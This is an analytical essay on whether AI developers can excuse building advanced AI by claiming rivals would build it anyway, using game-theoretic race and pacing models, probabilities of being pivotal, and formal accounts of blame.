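Knowing the direction does help if we also know what B is doing now. Suppose A and B are both building, and B gains by doing so. If their choices are substitutes, B would gain even more if A refrained, so B would build whether or not it could adapt. A developer that points to its rivals' current behaviour then has a good argument. If their choices are complements, B's current behaviour doesn't settle whether it would still build if A refrained. Now suppose A is building and B is idle because building would lose it money. If their choices are complements,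 A's withdrawal would make building even less attractive to B, so B would stay idle and A's choice would be pivotal under both readings. If they are substitutes, B might start building if A withdrew.

Since several companies are already building advanced AI, the important question is whether their choices are complements and, if so, whether the effect is strong enough to stop any of them. Researchers disagree about this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so each faces a committed rival. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it can count on the other to show restraint, as a reciprocating rival would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma account and argues that racing makes opponents more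 likely to race, which would make their choices complements.

The table starts from one equilibrium for each rival, but there may be others. If A has the same payoffs as the backup rival, there are three equilibria: only A builds, only B builds, or each builds with probability 3/4. If A then refrains while B keeps its plan, the chance of advanced AI is 0 in the first equilibrium, 1 in the second and 3/4 in the third. But if B knows from the start that A will refrain, B's only best plan is to build, so the chance is 1 whichever equilibrium we started from.

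With more rivals, there can be several answers even when everyone can adapt. Suppose A withdraws for good, and B and C then face each other with the reciprocating payoffs. There is one equilibrium in which both refrain, making the rival premise false, and another in which both build, making it true. Whether A's withdrawal prevented advanced AI therefore depends on which equilibrium B and C reach. If B and C are instead both backup rivals, there is an equilibrium in which only B builds and another in which only C does. Advanced AI exists in both, but A could not say who would replace it. There is also an equilibrium in which each builds with probability 3/4, which leaves a 1 in 16 chance that neither builds.

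### When the rival can see what A does

So far B has had to choose without seeing A's act. If B sees A's act before choosing, B's decision rule has to specify what B does if A builds and what B does if A refrains. B's act can then depend on A's even when B's rule is held fixed.

If the backup rival's rule is "build only if A refrains", like the waiting backup in the discussion of pre-emption, A is replaceable even under the post-policy reading. Likewise, if the reciprocating rival's rule is "do what A does", A's restraint leads B to refrain without any change of plan.

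The two readings now agree, as long as B has planned sensibly for both possibilities. They can still disagree if B's plan includes a threat it would not want to carry out. Vonk and colleagues show how this happens in a second version of their deterrence game, in which the attacker can see whether the deterrer is committed to retaliating. In one Nash equilibrium, the attacker plans to attack regardless, so the deterrer does not commit itself. But if the deterrer did commit itself, the attacker would lose 1,000 rather than 1 by attacking, so the plan to attack regardless is not credible. To exclude such plans, game theorists look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is the best available from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Only one of the three equilibria in this version of the game is subgame perfect. In it, the deterrer commits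 itself, and the attacker would attack only if the deterrer had not.

A reciprocating rival could make the same kind of threat by declaring that it will build whatever A does. If A has the same payoffs and believes the threat, it expects 0 from refraining and 1 from building, so it builds. B then builds too, and its threat is never tested. This is a Nash equilibrium, and A appears redundant if we change its act while holding B's declared rule fixed. But if A actually refrained, B would earn 1.5 by carrying out its threat and 2 by dropping it. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, B does what A does, so A refrains because it gets 2 by refraining and 1 by building. A developer that cites a rival's declared determination should therefore check whether the rival would still want to build after seeing others stop.

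Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference between the two readings comes from what agents know when they decide, rather than from the order of play. Having the later turn therefore doesn't guarantee that B can respond to A. B might start training a year after A quietly abandoned its project, yet have planned on the assumption that A was going ahead. B might also change its plans because of an announcement, before A has done anything.

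### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, offer another way to include rivals' responses. They turn a structural causal model into a tree of possible moves, called a causal concurrent game structure. Agents move in the order their variables appear in the causal model, and each combination of moves leads to a new branch. To find out what a group could achieve, Kerkhove and colleagues let its members move freely while everyone else follows the "causal strategy profile", which means doing what their equations prescribe given the moves so far.

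Their example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals the obstacle, a driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. If the detector sends no signal, the assistant, following its equation, keeps driving and the car crashes. The detector could therefore have changed the outcome on its own, given how the assistant responds. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it while everyone else followed the profile.

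If B's equation is "build only if A refrains", A cannot prevent advanced AI alone, but A and B can prevent it together if A refrains and B stays idle. If B's equation is "do what A does", A can prevent advanced AI alone by refraining.

These structures therefore give the post-policy answer for a rival that sees A's act. They can show which groups could have prevented an outcome without anyone having to estimate payoffs. But without payoffs, they cannot show whether B would have adopted a different equation if it had known A's plan from the start. Kerkhove and colleagues note that Hammond and colleagues take a game-theoretic approach and that they could add payoffs to their own models. Those models also exclude loops, so they cannot represent two developers whose plans depend on each other.

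### Secret, public and binding decisions to stop

Suppose A secretly cancels a training run and its rivals still believe it is in the race. The post-policy reading fits this decision because the rivals' plans don't change. A reciprocating rival keeps building, so A's restraint achieves nothing. A backup rival stays out, so nobody builds while the secret lasts.

Now suppose A irreversibly decides to stop, and its rivals can verify this before they commit themselves. The pre-policy reading fits this decision. A reciprocating rival now refrains too, while a backup rival builds the system instead. Secrecy and publicity therefore have opposite effects on these two rivals, and a developer that wants to prevent advanced AI would need to know which kind it faces before deciding whether to announce that it has stopped.

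A binding decision has this effect only if rivals know about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) illustrates this with a leader who chooses top or bottom and a follower who chooses left or right.

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | Leader 2, follower 1 | Leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 3, follower 2 |

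Top is always better for the leader, so without any commitment the follower expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader openly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader makes the same commitment in private, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues' text gives 2 for the private commitment, but their own payoffs give 1.)

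A public announcement that does not bind A falls in between, because its effect depends on how far rivals believe it. Let r be the probability B assigns to A actually refraining. With the payoffs above, the reciprocating rival expects 2r from refraining and 1.5r + (1 − r) from building, so it refrains only if r is above 2/3. The backup rival expects 3r − (1 − r) from building and 0 from refraining, so it builds once r is above 1/4. At r = 1/2, A's announcement brings in a backup rival but does not restrain a reciprocating one. The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but a vague promise to stop could have the same defect in practice.

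Some rivals may also know more than others. Hammond and colleagues define interventions that either every agent or no agent can take into account, and Mishra and colleagues extend the method to interventions that only some agents can see. Agents who cannot see the intervention fix their plans before it, and the others choose theirs after it. Suppose A stops building and privately gives B convincing evidence of this, but C hears nothing. Even if B and C would both refrain from building if they knew, C carries on, so advanced AI exists despite A's restraint.

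Secrets also tend to come out, so a secret decision may become public while rivals still have time to respond. How long that takes affects whether restraint can last. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to pace their development of AI, and finds that a longer lag before a rival can respond makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because the firm that breaks it can build a larger lead first. A reciprocating rival will likewise hold back only if it expects to notice in time if A starts building again.

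Developers who defend building usually have a public pause in mind. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, for instance, is that less careful developers would go ahead and set the pace of development. This is a prediction about what rivals would do if they knew about the pause, so the pre-policy reading is the right way to judge it. Evidence that rivals are building today, while Anthropic is also building, supports the prediction only if they are committed or if their choices are substitutes for Anthropic's.

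## The probability that one developer's choice is decisive

A developer can rarely be certain which kind of rival it faces, so "someone else will build it" is a claim about probability. If A refrains, there is some chance that nobody else builds it either. This is the chance that A's choice is decisive, and it can be large enough to matter even if A is right that a rival would probably step in.

Suppose there are n developers, one builder is enough, and A would certainly succeed if it tried. Each of A's n − 1 rivals would build with probability q if A refrained. (Earlier, q was the chance that at least one rival builds. Here it is each rival's own chance, and it should already include any strategic response to A's withdrawal.) If the rivals decide independently, we multiply their chances of refraining:

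Probability that A is pivotal = (1 − q)^(n − 1)

With five developers and q = 0.5, the probability is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. With q = 0.9, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

If some rivals are more likely to build than others, we multiply their individual chances of refraining, and the rival most likely to build has the greatest effect. Suppose one rival is 99% likely to build and the other three are each 10% likely. A is then pivotal with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.007. Averaging the four rivals' chances of building before using the formula would give 0.21, which is far too high. A developer that can name one rival nearly certain to build therefore has a good case for the rival premise, even if the others are unlikely to build.

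The psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, use one minus this product to measure how replaceable a person is. They note that people judge such probabilities poorly. If three possible replacements are each 75% likely to be available, the chance that at least one is available is 98%. If each is 25% likely, the chance is 58%, but people tend to think the two chances are much closer than they are.

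### Rivals who stop together

The figure of 0.0001 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose each rival still builds with probability 0.9, but a single factor determines whether all four build or none do. A is then pivotal with probability 0.1, a thousand times the earlier figure. Adding more rivals subject to the same factor would not reduce this probability.

Each rival is 90% likely to build in both cases, so studying the rivals one at a time would not reveal the difference. Those separate probabilities are compatible with any chance of being pivotal from 0 to 0.1. The chance is 0 if at least one rival always carries on when others drop out.

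Even a small correlation between rivals' decisions can make A much more likely to be pivotal. If there is a 10% chance that a shared factor decides for all four rivals, and they otherwise decide independently, A is pivotal with probability of about 0.01, a hundred times higher than if they always decided independently. A's uncertainty about how likely its rivals are to build can have a similar effect. Suppose A is 80% sure that every rival is certain to build, but thinks there is a 20% chance that each has an independent 50% chance of building. Each rival is still 90% likely to build overall, but A is pivotal with probability 0.2 × 0.0625, or 0.0125.

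Election researchers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that one vote decides the result. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2014) examine how correlation between votes changes the order of magnitude of that chance. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Toby Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. He finds that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters.

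Developers get a similar answer if A treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A's chance of being pivotal is then exactly 1/n, or 0.2 with five developers. But Ord's result does not carry over in general, because a vote is decisive when the two sides are evenly matched, whereas A is pivotal only if every rival refrains. Someone who accepts the rival premise also thinks the outcome is nearly certain.

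Several things could stop all of A's rivals at once. The rivals may buy chips from the same manufacturer or be subject to the same law. They may all rely on a training method that stops producing improvements. Or their boards may read the same evidence of danger and all find it convincing.

However, some of these would stop A too. If a chip shortage halts the whole industry, nobody can build the system, so A's choice is not pivotal. The 0.1 in the example is right only if A could still build when its rivals had stopped, perhaps because it had stockpiled chips or solved the technical problem. Shared reasoning, by contrast, leaves every company able to go ahead. If all of A's rivals decided that a system was too dangerous to build and A disagreed, A alone would determine whether it existed. The rival premise is therefore least secure when the evidence of danger is strong enough to persuade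 everyone else.

### Small chances and large stakes

We can decide whether a small chance of being pivotal matters by multiplying it by the harm at stake and comparing the result with what the developer gains by building. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) use this rule in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* to describe people who care only about consequences.

Under the earlier payoffs, A gains 2 from building and loses 10 if advanced AI exists, so it builds whenever its chance of being pivotal is below 0.2. But the 10 covers only A's own loss. If the harm to everyone is 10,000 in the same units, a developer that counted all of it would build only if its chance of being pivotal was below 0.0002. The table assumes that a rival's system would do as much harm as A's.

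| A's four rivals | Chance that A is pivotal | Expected harm avoided by refraining, counting only A's loss of 10 | Expected harm avoided by refraining, counting everyone's loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, q = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.625, so build | 625, so refrain |
| Independent, q = 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001, so build | 1, so build |
| 80% chance that all are certain to build, 20% chance that q = 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.125, so build | 125, so refrain |
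| All build or all refrain, q = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1, so build | 1,000, so refrain |

A developer that counts only its own loss builds in every row. One that counts everyone's loss refrains in every row except the second, where its rivals are both very likely to build and independent of one another. The numbers are invented, but when the possible harm is thousands of times the private gain, the defence that a rival would build anyway is weak unless the developer is almost certain of it.

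More rivals eventually strengthen the defence. Ord points out that in an election, the total value at stake grows with the number of voters, which makes up for each voter's smaller chance of being decisive. The harm from advanced AI doesn't grow with the number of developers in the same way. But with a harm of 10,000 and q = 0.5, building would become the better choice only once there were 13 independent rivals, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

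Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when their chance of being pivotal falls. In one experiment, 124 people each chose whether to accept €10 and have a mouse killed, and 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, where a single acceptance was enough to kill eight mice. This time 58.6% accepted, and every group's mice died. From participants' choices and beliefs, the researchers estimate that only 8.9% would have accepted if each had decided alone about eight mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, which participants learned only afterwards.)

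In a second experiment, a group's donation to a children's cancer charity went ahead only if all eight members gave up €10. Of the participants, 41.7% gave up the money. If we treat the members as independent, the chance that a person's seven partners would all do so was 0.417 to the seventh power, or 0.22%. Participants estimated a much higher chance. When they repeated the choice after learning that their donation had failed, another 12.5% of them took the money. More accurate beliefs about their own influence seem to have made them less generous.

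Not everyone follows the rule, though. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were sure they would not be pivotal still refused the money. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in experiments reported in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. Their results were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's influence.

### Blame when a replacement is likely

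Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the same kind of probability to measure blame. They begin with how much more likely the act made the bad outcome, compared with some alternative act. If the alternative would have made the outcome just as likely or more so, this difference is 0. They then reduce the difference if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

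Blameworthiness = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. Cost is included because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

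If A builds, advanced AI is certain to exist. If A refrains, advanced AI exists unless every rival refrains too. Building therefore raises the probability of advanced AI by A's chance of being pivotal. If we count the 2 units that A would give up by refraining as the extra cost and set N at 10, A's blameworthiness is 0.8 times that chance. This is 0.00008 for the independent rivals with q = 0.9 and 0.08 for the rivals that stop together.

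A developer that is justifiably confident that another would build in its place gets almost no blame under this definition, even though its decision to build may still be a cause of the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, but they find it "somewhat disconcerting". Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who destroy a lake's fish stocks and each get a blame score close to 0. They call this a problem and also define blame for the group.

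The definition gives the no-difference premise only limited support, because it already makes blame depend on making a difference. It does partly match how people judge responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg showed participants a ship built by a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor, and varied how many other people could have filled each role. Participants judged a worker less responsible the more replacements that worker had, and the first replacement reduced their judgments the most. But these effects were fairly small, and the experiments covered only good outcomes, though Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad ones.

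The score also depends on which outcome we ask about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent who can pull a lever when six people are about to die. Pulling it would not help five of them, but would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths but is to some degree blameworthy for the sixth. Similarly, A might deserve almost no blame for the existence of advanced AI but considerable blame for its arriving a year sooner.

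A developer that profits from building has a motive to believe that others would build anyway, so it matters whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that they need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

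Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people adopt convenient beliefs about others. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) ran a game in which some players could take more of their partners' tokens than others could. Those players took more, and were also more likely to believe that their partners had acted corruptly, even when there was a prize for accuracy. But in *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2023) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect; if anything, the bias went the other way. Falk and colleagues asked people with no stake in the charity experiment to estimate a participant's chance of being pivotal, and their estimates were close to the participants' own.

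We should therefore not assume that developers exaggerate how replaceable they are, although they have far more than €10 at stake. We can criticise their estimates without proving bias, because an honest estimate can still be wrong, as the doctor's was. A developer that multiplies its rivals' separate probabilities without checking what might stop them all makes a similar mistake, and in the example above it understates its blameworthiness a thousandfold. Correctly predicting what rivals will do is not a full defence either. Friedenberg and Halpern see nothing unreasonable in the fishermen's beliefs, because each correctly predicted that the others would overfish, but the predictions came true because all the fishermen acted on them.

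### One's own choice as evidence

The choices of A's rivals may be correlated with A's choice as well as with one another. If A and its rivals have similar staff, incentives and information, A's decision to refrain might be evidence that the rivals will refrain too.

Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) explains how choices can match without influencing each other. If a county in New Hampshire and one in California voted alike in many elections, we would attribute this to similar voters responding to similar pressures, not to one county influencing the other. Likewise, two children at opposite ends of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.

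Hofstadter then argues, more controversially, that perfectly rational players should cooperate in a game where each earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but all earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. He says they would all reach the same answer, so each should choose as if choosing for everyone. When he invited twenty friends to play, five of the first seven replies he describes were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. One defector, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

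Under the evidential reading, A should judge each option by how likely advanced AI is *given that* A chooses it. Suppose A's rivals will either all build or all refrain, and A estimates a 10% chance that they refrain. Because they reason much as A does, A would raise that estimate to 50% if it learned that it would refrain too. With a gain of 2 from building and a loss of 10 if anyone builds, refraining has an expected value of −5 and building −8, so A should refrain.

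A causal decision theorist would object that A's choice does not affect what its rivals do. They are 10% likely to refrain whatever A does, so refraining is worth −9 and building is better. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, base rational choice on what would happen if one performed each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* applies this to two players who are psychological twins. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but does not cause the other to do so.

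The two sides disagree about whether to use the probability of advanced AI after observing that A refrains or after making A refrain, a distinction the chip example illustrated. A shared cause of the rivals' choices matters on either view, because it raised A's chance of being pivotal from 0.0001 to 0.1 and this increase didn't depend on A's choice being evidence about theirs.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, shows that the disagreement doesn't require near-identical players. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million only if the other declines the $1,000. People who favour declining point out that a prisoner who declines probably has a like-minded partner, and so will probably get the million. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners are, because a prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the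 million. The two views conflict whenever a prisoner thinks the chance of the two choosing alike is, on average, above 50.05%.

A weak correlation can also be enough to make the two views about AI diverge. In the example with four independent rivals, q = 0.9 and a harm of 10,000, building was narrowly better. If A's restraint were evidence that each rival's chance of refraining was 12% rather than 10%, the chance that all four refrain would rise to about 0.0002. The expected harm avoided would then be just over 2, enough for the evidential reading to favour refraining. If only A's own loss of 10 were at stake, each rival's chance of refraining would have to rise to about 67% for that reading to favour refraining, since a single builder is enough to cause the outcome.

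Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis gives too little weight to his own argument. He imagines a universe in which an exact double copies everything he does. He can make certain that his double throws a stone by throwing one himself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done.

That reply is most persuasive for exact doubles, and rival companies are far from identical. They have different owners, finances and governments, and A can often learn more about them from their spending and public statements than from its own decision. The evidential reading might still give a developer some reason to refrain, but only if the developer can learn something new about its rivals from its own choice. If rivals can see A refrain and respond, A's choice affects theirs causally, and both sides of the dispute would take that into account.

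## When racing and restraint are both stable

A model in which every AI developer races in equilibrium does not prove the rival premise. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by stopping alone if its rivals kept to their plans. But those rivals might not keep racing after one developer stopped, and in some models they would not.

If B must choose without seeing what A does, holding B's plan to build fixed assumes that B would build even if A stopped. If B can see A's choice, its plan may include a response, such as the earlier rule "do what A does". Against a rival following that rule, A gains by stopping if it prefers mutual restraint to a race, so racing is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium supports the rival premise only if the rivals plan to race even after seeing A stop, and would still want to do so once A had stopped.

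Some game theorists have dropped the assumption that rivals' plans stay fixed when a player changes its own. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), a player may believe that others could detect its intention to switch plans and switch theirs in response.

### When believing the argument makes it true

Suppose two developers choose at the same time whether to build. The two games in the table differ only in what a developer gets by building alone.

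| This developer | The other developer | Payoff if building always pays | Payoff if building pays only when the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 2 | 2 |
| Builds | Refrains | 3 | 1.5 |
| Builds | Builds | 1 | 1 |
| Refrains | Builds | 0 | 0 |

When building alone is worth 3, a developer gains 1 by building, whether or not the other builds. Both build, although each would prefer the 2 it gets when both refrain. Neither needs to predict what the other will do, so believing the replaceability argument doesn't affect the outcome.

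When building alone has a payoff of 1.5, both developers have the same payoffs as the reciprocating rival described earlier. There are two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which both refrain. Each developer refrains only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

Suppose each developer starts 70% confident that the other will refrain, so both plan to refrain. A then reads an essay arguing that someone will always build, and A's confidence falls to 60%, so it builds. B hears about it and builds too. The essay's prediction has come true, and A can point to B's project as proof, but B would have refrained if A had not been persuaded.

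It is hard to tell from developers' statements which game they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A developer in either game prefers a joint pause to a race, so both answers fit either game. The worry about enforcement is more natural in the game where building alone has a payoff of 3, because a developer would then break the agreement even if it trusted the others to keep it.

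The same ambiguity affects *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing the whole frontier. In both games, a developer faces that pressure if it expects its rivals to build.

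Even when each developer does better by building whatever the other does, restraint can be stable if others would notice a change of plan. Suppose both developers plan to refrain and A considers building. If B would notice and build too with probability t, A expects a payoff of 3(1 − t) + t, or 3 − 2t, from building. When t is above one half, this is less than the 2 it gets by refraining. *Translucent Players* (2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas. However, the theory allows players to hold any belief about how others would respond, so it can show that a belief would justify restraint but not that the belief is correct.

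### Two firms and a safety threshold

Developers also choose how fast to go and can change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this, starting from Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, advances at a constant speed g below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk does not fall as the leader gets further above it. Racing means going at speed 1, and pacing means going at speed g to keep level with safety.

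A firm's profit per unit of time is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

So α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Because the risk can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as it actually is. For two firms tied at the threshold, and measured relative to their current profit:

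Value of pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Value of racing together = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Comparing these gives the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and a firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

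The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leading firm whose rival always races. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up more growth than it would if both slowed, because its rival's progress keeps hurting it. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, the leader still gains by slowing for a while, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | In the example below | Which plans are equilibria |
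|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

These results are for Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms base their plans only on current capabilities and safety, and each plan is the best available from every possible position. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so if firms lost nothing from a rival's progress, there would be no range where racing and pacing were both stable.

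Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience among firms all favour pacing. A developer that believes its technology is very dangerous therefore has less reason to assume that a well-informed rival would race regardless.

### One slowdown, two outcomes

The economists' main example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The risk rises in proportion to the distance above safety, steeply enough to give an effective hazard of 0.9. Racing from the threshold carries about an 80% chance of disaster within one unit of time. For tied firms, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345, so both prefer to pace.

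Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20, equal to safety, while its rival's is 0.10. The leader considers slowing to the pace of safety until the rival, which is racing, catches up. The gap of 0.10 closes at a speed of 0.5, so catching up takes 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader's progress raises its profit exactly as fast as the rival's lowers it, so its profit stays constant and it earns about 0.150. Discounted back to the start, whatever follows is worth 0.549 of its value at the moment the rival catches up.

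| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows, then paces | Paces | 0.370 |

If the rival always races, the leader gets a short period of safety from the slowdown but loses its lead, and it does slightly worse than by racing from the start. Racing is therefore an equilibrium. But if the rival plans to pace once it has drawn level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 and leads to permanent safety, so pacing is also an equilibrium.

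These two rivals, like the committed and reciprocating ones, look alike until the leader holds back. Here, the evidence that would settle the premise about the rival appears only after the leader has slowed for long enough to lose its lead.

But if capability is already far above safety, firms would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting for safety to catch up, so the leader races even under the pacing plan. A replaceability argument that was false early in a race could therefore become true later because developers acted on it.

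### Threats and hidden models

Firms can also base their plans on how others have behaved. Under a grim trigger, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the risk never exceeds (1 − g)α, this plan can sustain pacing from a tie on the safety threshold if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The limit on risk ensures that the firms would want to carry out the threat to race. The example above has no such limit, but if the risk were a constant 0.9 whenever capability exceeded safety, the values would again be 0.40 and 0.345 and the threat would work.

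A rival following a grim trigger is ready to race at any moment, and may say so publicly. That readiness makes it worthwhile for this developer to hold back. It does not support the replaceability argument, which requires the rival to race even if this developer holds back.

A grim trigger is much less useful once a race has begun, because under it both firms race forever whatever happens next. If one developer stopped midway, its rival would carry on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a more forgiving plan for the United States. It would pause as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume development only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race. Lifland was replying to an essay in which Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The plan has the advantage of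 testing the rival premise before relying on it, although the United States would lose some of its lead during the test.

Threats work only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and companies often have unreleased internal models. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys its model, after a lag L, a firm that cheats can build a secret lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant risk of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that pacing is stable for lags up to about 0.61 units of time, which allow a secret lead of up to 0.30. With a longer lag, cheating has a higher payoff than the 0.40 from pacing.

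Firms could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, that tracks the work from inside the company. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between countries, similarly finds that cheaper monitoring and faster responses keep cooperation possible for longer.

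### How much trust restraint needs

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, assumes that stopping is irreversible. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race by the capability level at which a firm left racing alone would rather stop too. Each firm knows that if it stops at that level, the other will also stop out of self-interest, so neither goes further.

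If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, racing forever can also be an equilibrium. Doubts about the rival can have a worse effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be either a rational profit-maximiser or a type that never stops, and that neither knows which it faces. In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74 times.

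If a firm takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas give these results:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 8.7% | Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster |
| About 8.7% to 17.4% | Racing forever and stopping at once are both equilibria |
| Above about 17.4% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever: at a 50% chance, the probability is at most 4.4% |

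Two rational firms with too little trust will race to disaster even though each would get more than eight times as much if both stopped. Each is wrong about the other, but neither finds out because both act on the mistake. Still, a firm needs very little trust to avoid this. In this example, a race is certain only if firms are more than 91% sure that their rivals would never stop, so a general suspicion that someone else would probably build does not guarantee one.

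Faster news does not always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When firms think there is about an 8% chance that a rival is rational, cutting the average delay in news below 2.3 units of time eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about 0.56.

### Two states that can race or pause

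*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which Edward Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, concerns countries rather than companies. Two states simultaneously decide whether to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant area, or to pause. The model has four main quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
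- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.

If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states, but there is no such risk if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on expert surveys. One of the states still wins even if both pause, so pausing does not mean giving up.

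Suppose two equally capable states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. If the other state pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing only 0.08. If the other state races, pausing is worth −0.43 and racing −0.33. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so pausing together and racing together are both stable.

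The formulas in the paper's appendix give the full range of costs for which this is true:

| Equally capable states | Pausing together is stable if C is at least | Racing together is stable if C is at most |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
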